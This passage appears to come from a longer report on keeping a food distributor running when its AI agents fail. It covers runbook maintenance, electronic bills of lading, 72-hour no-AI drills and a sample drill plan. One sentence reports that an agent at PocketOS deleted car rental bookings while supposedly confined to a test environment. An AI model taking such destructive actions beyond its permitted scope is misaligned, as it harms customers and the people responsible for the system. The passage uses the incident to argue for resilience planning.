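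The priorities need to include quantities as well as customers' names. If a hospital usually orders 60 cases but can manage with 30, the dispatcher can send the other 30 to a school. CISA's acting director told reporters that transport companies and energy utilities can choose which customers to serve when capacity is short.

Keeping these pages current is dull, and firms may want an agent to do it. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried this with a team of eight software engineers across 232 incidents. For eight weeks, an agent used the team's runbook to comment on each new incident. For another nine weeks, it also compared the runbook with what people had done to resolve each incident and suggested edits for them to review.

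D'Antonio and Xie are optimistic but admit that their measurements are not convincing. They report 28 runbook updates, but their weekly counts add up to 49, with 28 in the first eight weeks and 21 after the agent began to suggest edits. Because the second period had twice as many incidents, updates fell from 36 to 14 per 100 incidents. The average time to resolve an automatic alarm rose slightly, from 4.2 to 4.7 days. The study had no period without the agent for comparison, and the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is old.

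The engineers said they found the agent helpful, and their reviews caught at least one bad suggestion, which was to check a log file that didn't exist. But the runbook also grew by a third, to about 82,000 words. That would take more than five hours to read, and a dispatcher with an unconfirmed truck needs one page.

Another problem is that the method relies on examples of what people did, and if agents handle every order, there is no recent manual work to use. The distributor would have to get that information from rehearsals.

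### Trade documents that must not exist twice

Staff can safely print most of a distributor's records, but some trade documents, such as bills of lading, are exceptions. A shipping line issues a bill of lading when it takes goods on board, and whoever holds the original can claim the goods at the port. Traders can sell a cargo while it is at sea by handing over the bill, and banks accept it as security for loans.

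Suppose the distributor imports a container of cheese under an electronic bill of lading. The platform that holds the bill fails, and a clerk prints a copy. If the printout also counted as an original, the distributor could use it to sell the cheese while a bank held the electronic bill as security. Both the buyer and the bank could then demand the container, but the shipping line could give it to only one of them.

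The UN's Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records of 2017, a template for national laws, allows a document to switch between paper and electronic form only if a new version replaces the old one. The new version must include a statement that the document has changed form, and the old one loses its effect. The UK's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 has a similar rule and also requires the parties to meet any contractual conditions for the change. The rights and liabilities carry over to the new document. While the document is electronic, a reliable system has to ensure that two rival holders can't control it at once.

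An emergency printout is only a copy of the electronic bill. The dispatcher can read the container number from it, but it doesn't entitle her to the cheese. Properly converting the bill to paper may require the failed platform, both to establish who controls the electronic version and to disable it. The runbook should name people to call at the platform, the shipping line and the bank. Shipping lines sometimes release goods without the bill in return for a written promise, often backed by a bank, to cover any loss. For fresh food, the distributor should agree the terms of this promise in advance.

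The risk returns when the firm restores its systems. If it converts the bill to paper on Tuesday and later restores Monday's backup, its own records will show the electronic bill as valid. An agent could then try to use that bill, so someone has to correct the record before the agents restart.

### Proving that people can cope

A proposal from the AI safety field would have institutions prove that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. It doesn't count a plan as a fallback unless people have rehearsed it. Institutions would measure how long people take to get safe manual control, their error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. They would also track how often staff overrule the AI and how often they practise manual work. After a failure, the AI would at first only advise, while people did the work and compared its suggestions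 with their own decisions.

The proposal is mainly about chemical plants, where people can aim to keep one unit stable. For the distributor, 72 hours could mean three working days with 960 orders, of which staff could handle 360. Whether that counts as a pass depends on which 360 they choose. The firm needs to state the minimum service first, as ISO 22301 requires, or it could claim success after delivering only the easy orders.

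No logistics firm seems to have published the results of a drill run without its AI agents. The 72-hour proposal includes an imaginary example in which operators expect to stabilise a plant in 15 to 30 minutes but take much longer. The American Hospital Association also passed the advice to practise on to hospitals in *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026). CISA had begun its first few assessments of infrastructure operators by May, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but no results appear to be public.

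The best available evidence comes from real failures. The Japanese ransomware attacks and the UK flight-plan failure both suggest that preparation helps, but neither shows how often a firm should practise.

### The case against frequent drills

Official advice on how often to rehearse varies. AWS recommends a discussion exercise every three months, in which staff talk through the runbook, and a full drill every six months, in which they carry it out away from the live system. The sample policy in Swanson and colleagues' guide includes a yearly test. Neither source gives evidence for its intervals.

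Live drills are disruptive. If the distributor switched off its real agents for four hours, it would build up a backlog of 100 orders and need almost seven hours to clear it, and some customers would get their food late. A drill on a copy of the systems avoids this, but only if the copy can't reach the outside world. A badly separated drill could order real trucks. The agent that deleted the car rental bookings at PocketOS was supposed to be working in a test environment.

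Even a safe drill takes staff time. For six people, four two-hour discussions and two five-hour drills a year come to 108 staff hours, plus preparation. That is under three weeks of one person's work, which seems manageable for a firm with 80,000 orders a year. A small haulier with three office staff might reasonably decide to skip the rehearsals and close for a day if the system fails.

A more serious objection is that drills can create false confidence. Managers tend to schedule them for a quiet week, when the most experienced people are in. Staff know the problem isn't real, and colleagues playing the hauliers answer at once. A firm that passes under these conditions may give its AI agents more freedom and keep fewer people. The share of staff who have taken part is an especially weak measure of readiness, because people can attend a drill without learning anything.

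Clerks can get some practice without a drill. Handling 15 real orders a week by hand would take each clerk about an hour and maintain the basic skill. It wouldn't teach anyone to deal with ten unconfirmed trucks at once, so the firm would still need an occasional full rehearsal.

### A drill for the distributor

The distributor could replay a busy afternoon from the previous month on a copy of its systems. The organisers know what happened to each order, so they can check the results. Colleagues play the customers and hauliers from a script, and some should be slow to answer. The most experienced dispatcher should sit out at least one drill a year.

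At 3:15 p.m. in the replay, the organisers switch off the agents' accounts, the interface for talking to them, and any AI assistant that staff use to search the runbook. In the next drill they also switch off the order and warehouse databases, which leaves staff with the last half-hourly snapshot and the paper folder. In a third drill, they leave the agents running and plant mistakes, such as promising the same cheddar to two customers. They don't announce when the mistakes begin, because staff have to notice them.

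| What the organisers time | First target | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agents and holding their outgoing messages | 10 minutes after someone notices a problem | A message leaves after the stop |
| Logging in to every system still running | 15 minutes | Someone needs a password that isn't in the folder |
| Listing the open commitments | 30 minutes | The list omits an unconfirmed truck |
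| Calling hauliers about the ten unconfirmed bookings | 90 minutes | Staff book a second truck for the same job |
| Handling the urgent orders | 8 p.m., when hauliers stop taking bookings | A hospital or school has no food reserved or no truck |
| Finding the planted mistakes | 11 p.m., when picking starts | A wrong item reaches the picking list |

The targets are guesses, and the firm should replace them after the first drill. It should also record how many orders staff complete each hour. Completing fewer than 15 isn't a failure in itself, but the firm has to put the lower number in the plan.

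By a rough calculation, the first drill would probably fail. Between 3:15 and 8 p.m., 190 orders arrive, of which about 63 are urgent. Staff spend 40 minutes of that time calling hauliers, which leaves four hours and five minutes, enough to handle 61 orders. Two urgent orders would be left over even if nobody made a mistake or stopped to read the log. The distributor could fix this by having someone from another department make the calls, if that person has practised too.

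The drill should continue until the agents are running again. Staff enter their paper orders into the copied system, mark completed work as done, and restart the agents there. If an agent then tries to ship an order that staff have already sent, the firm has failed the drill, even if the rest of it went well.
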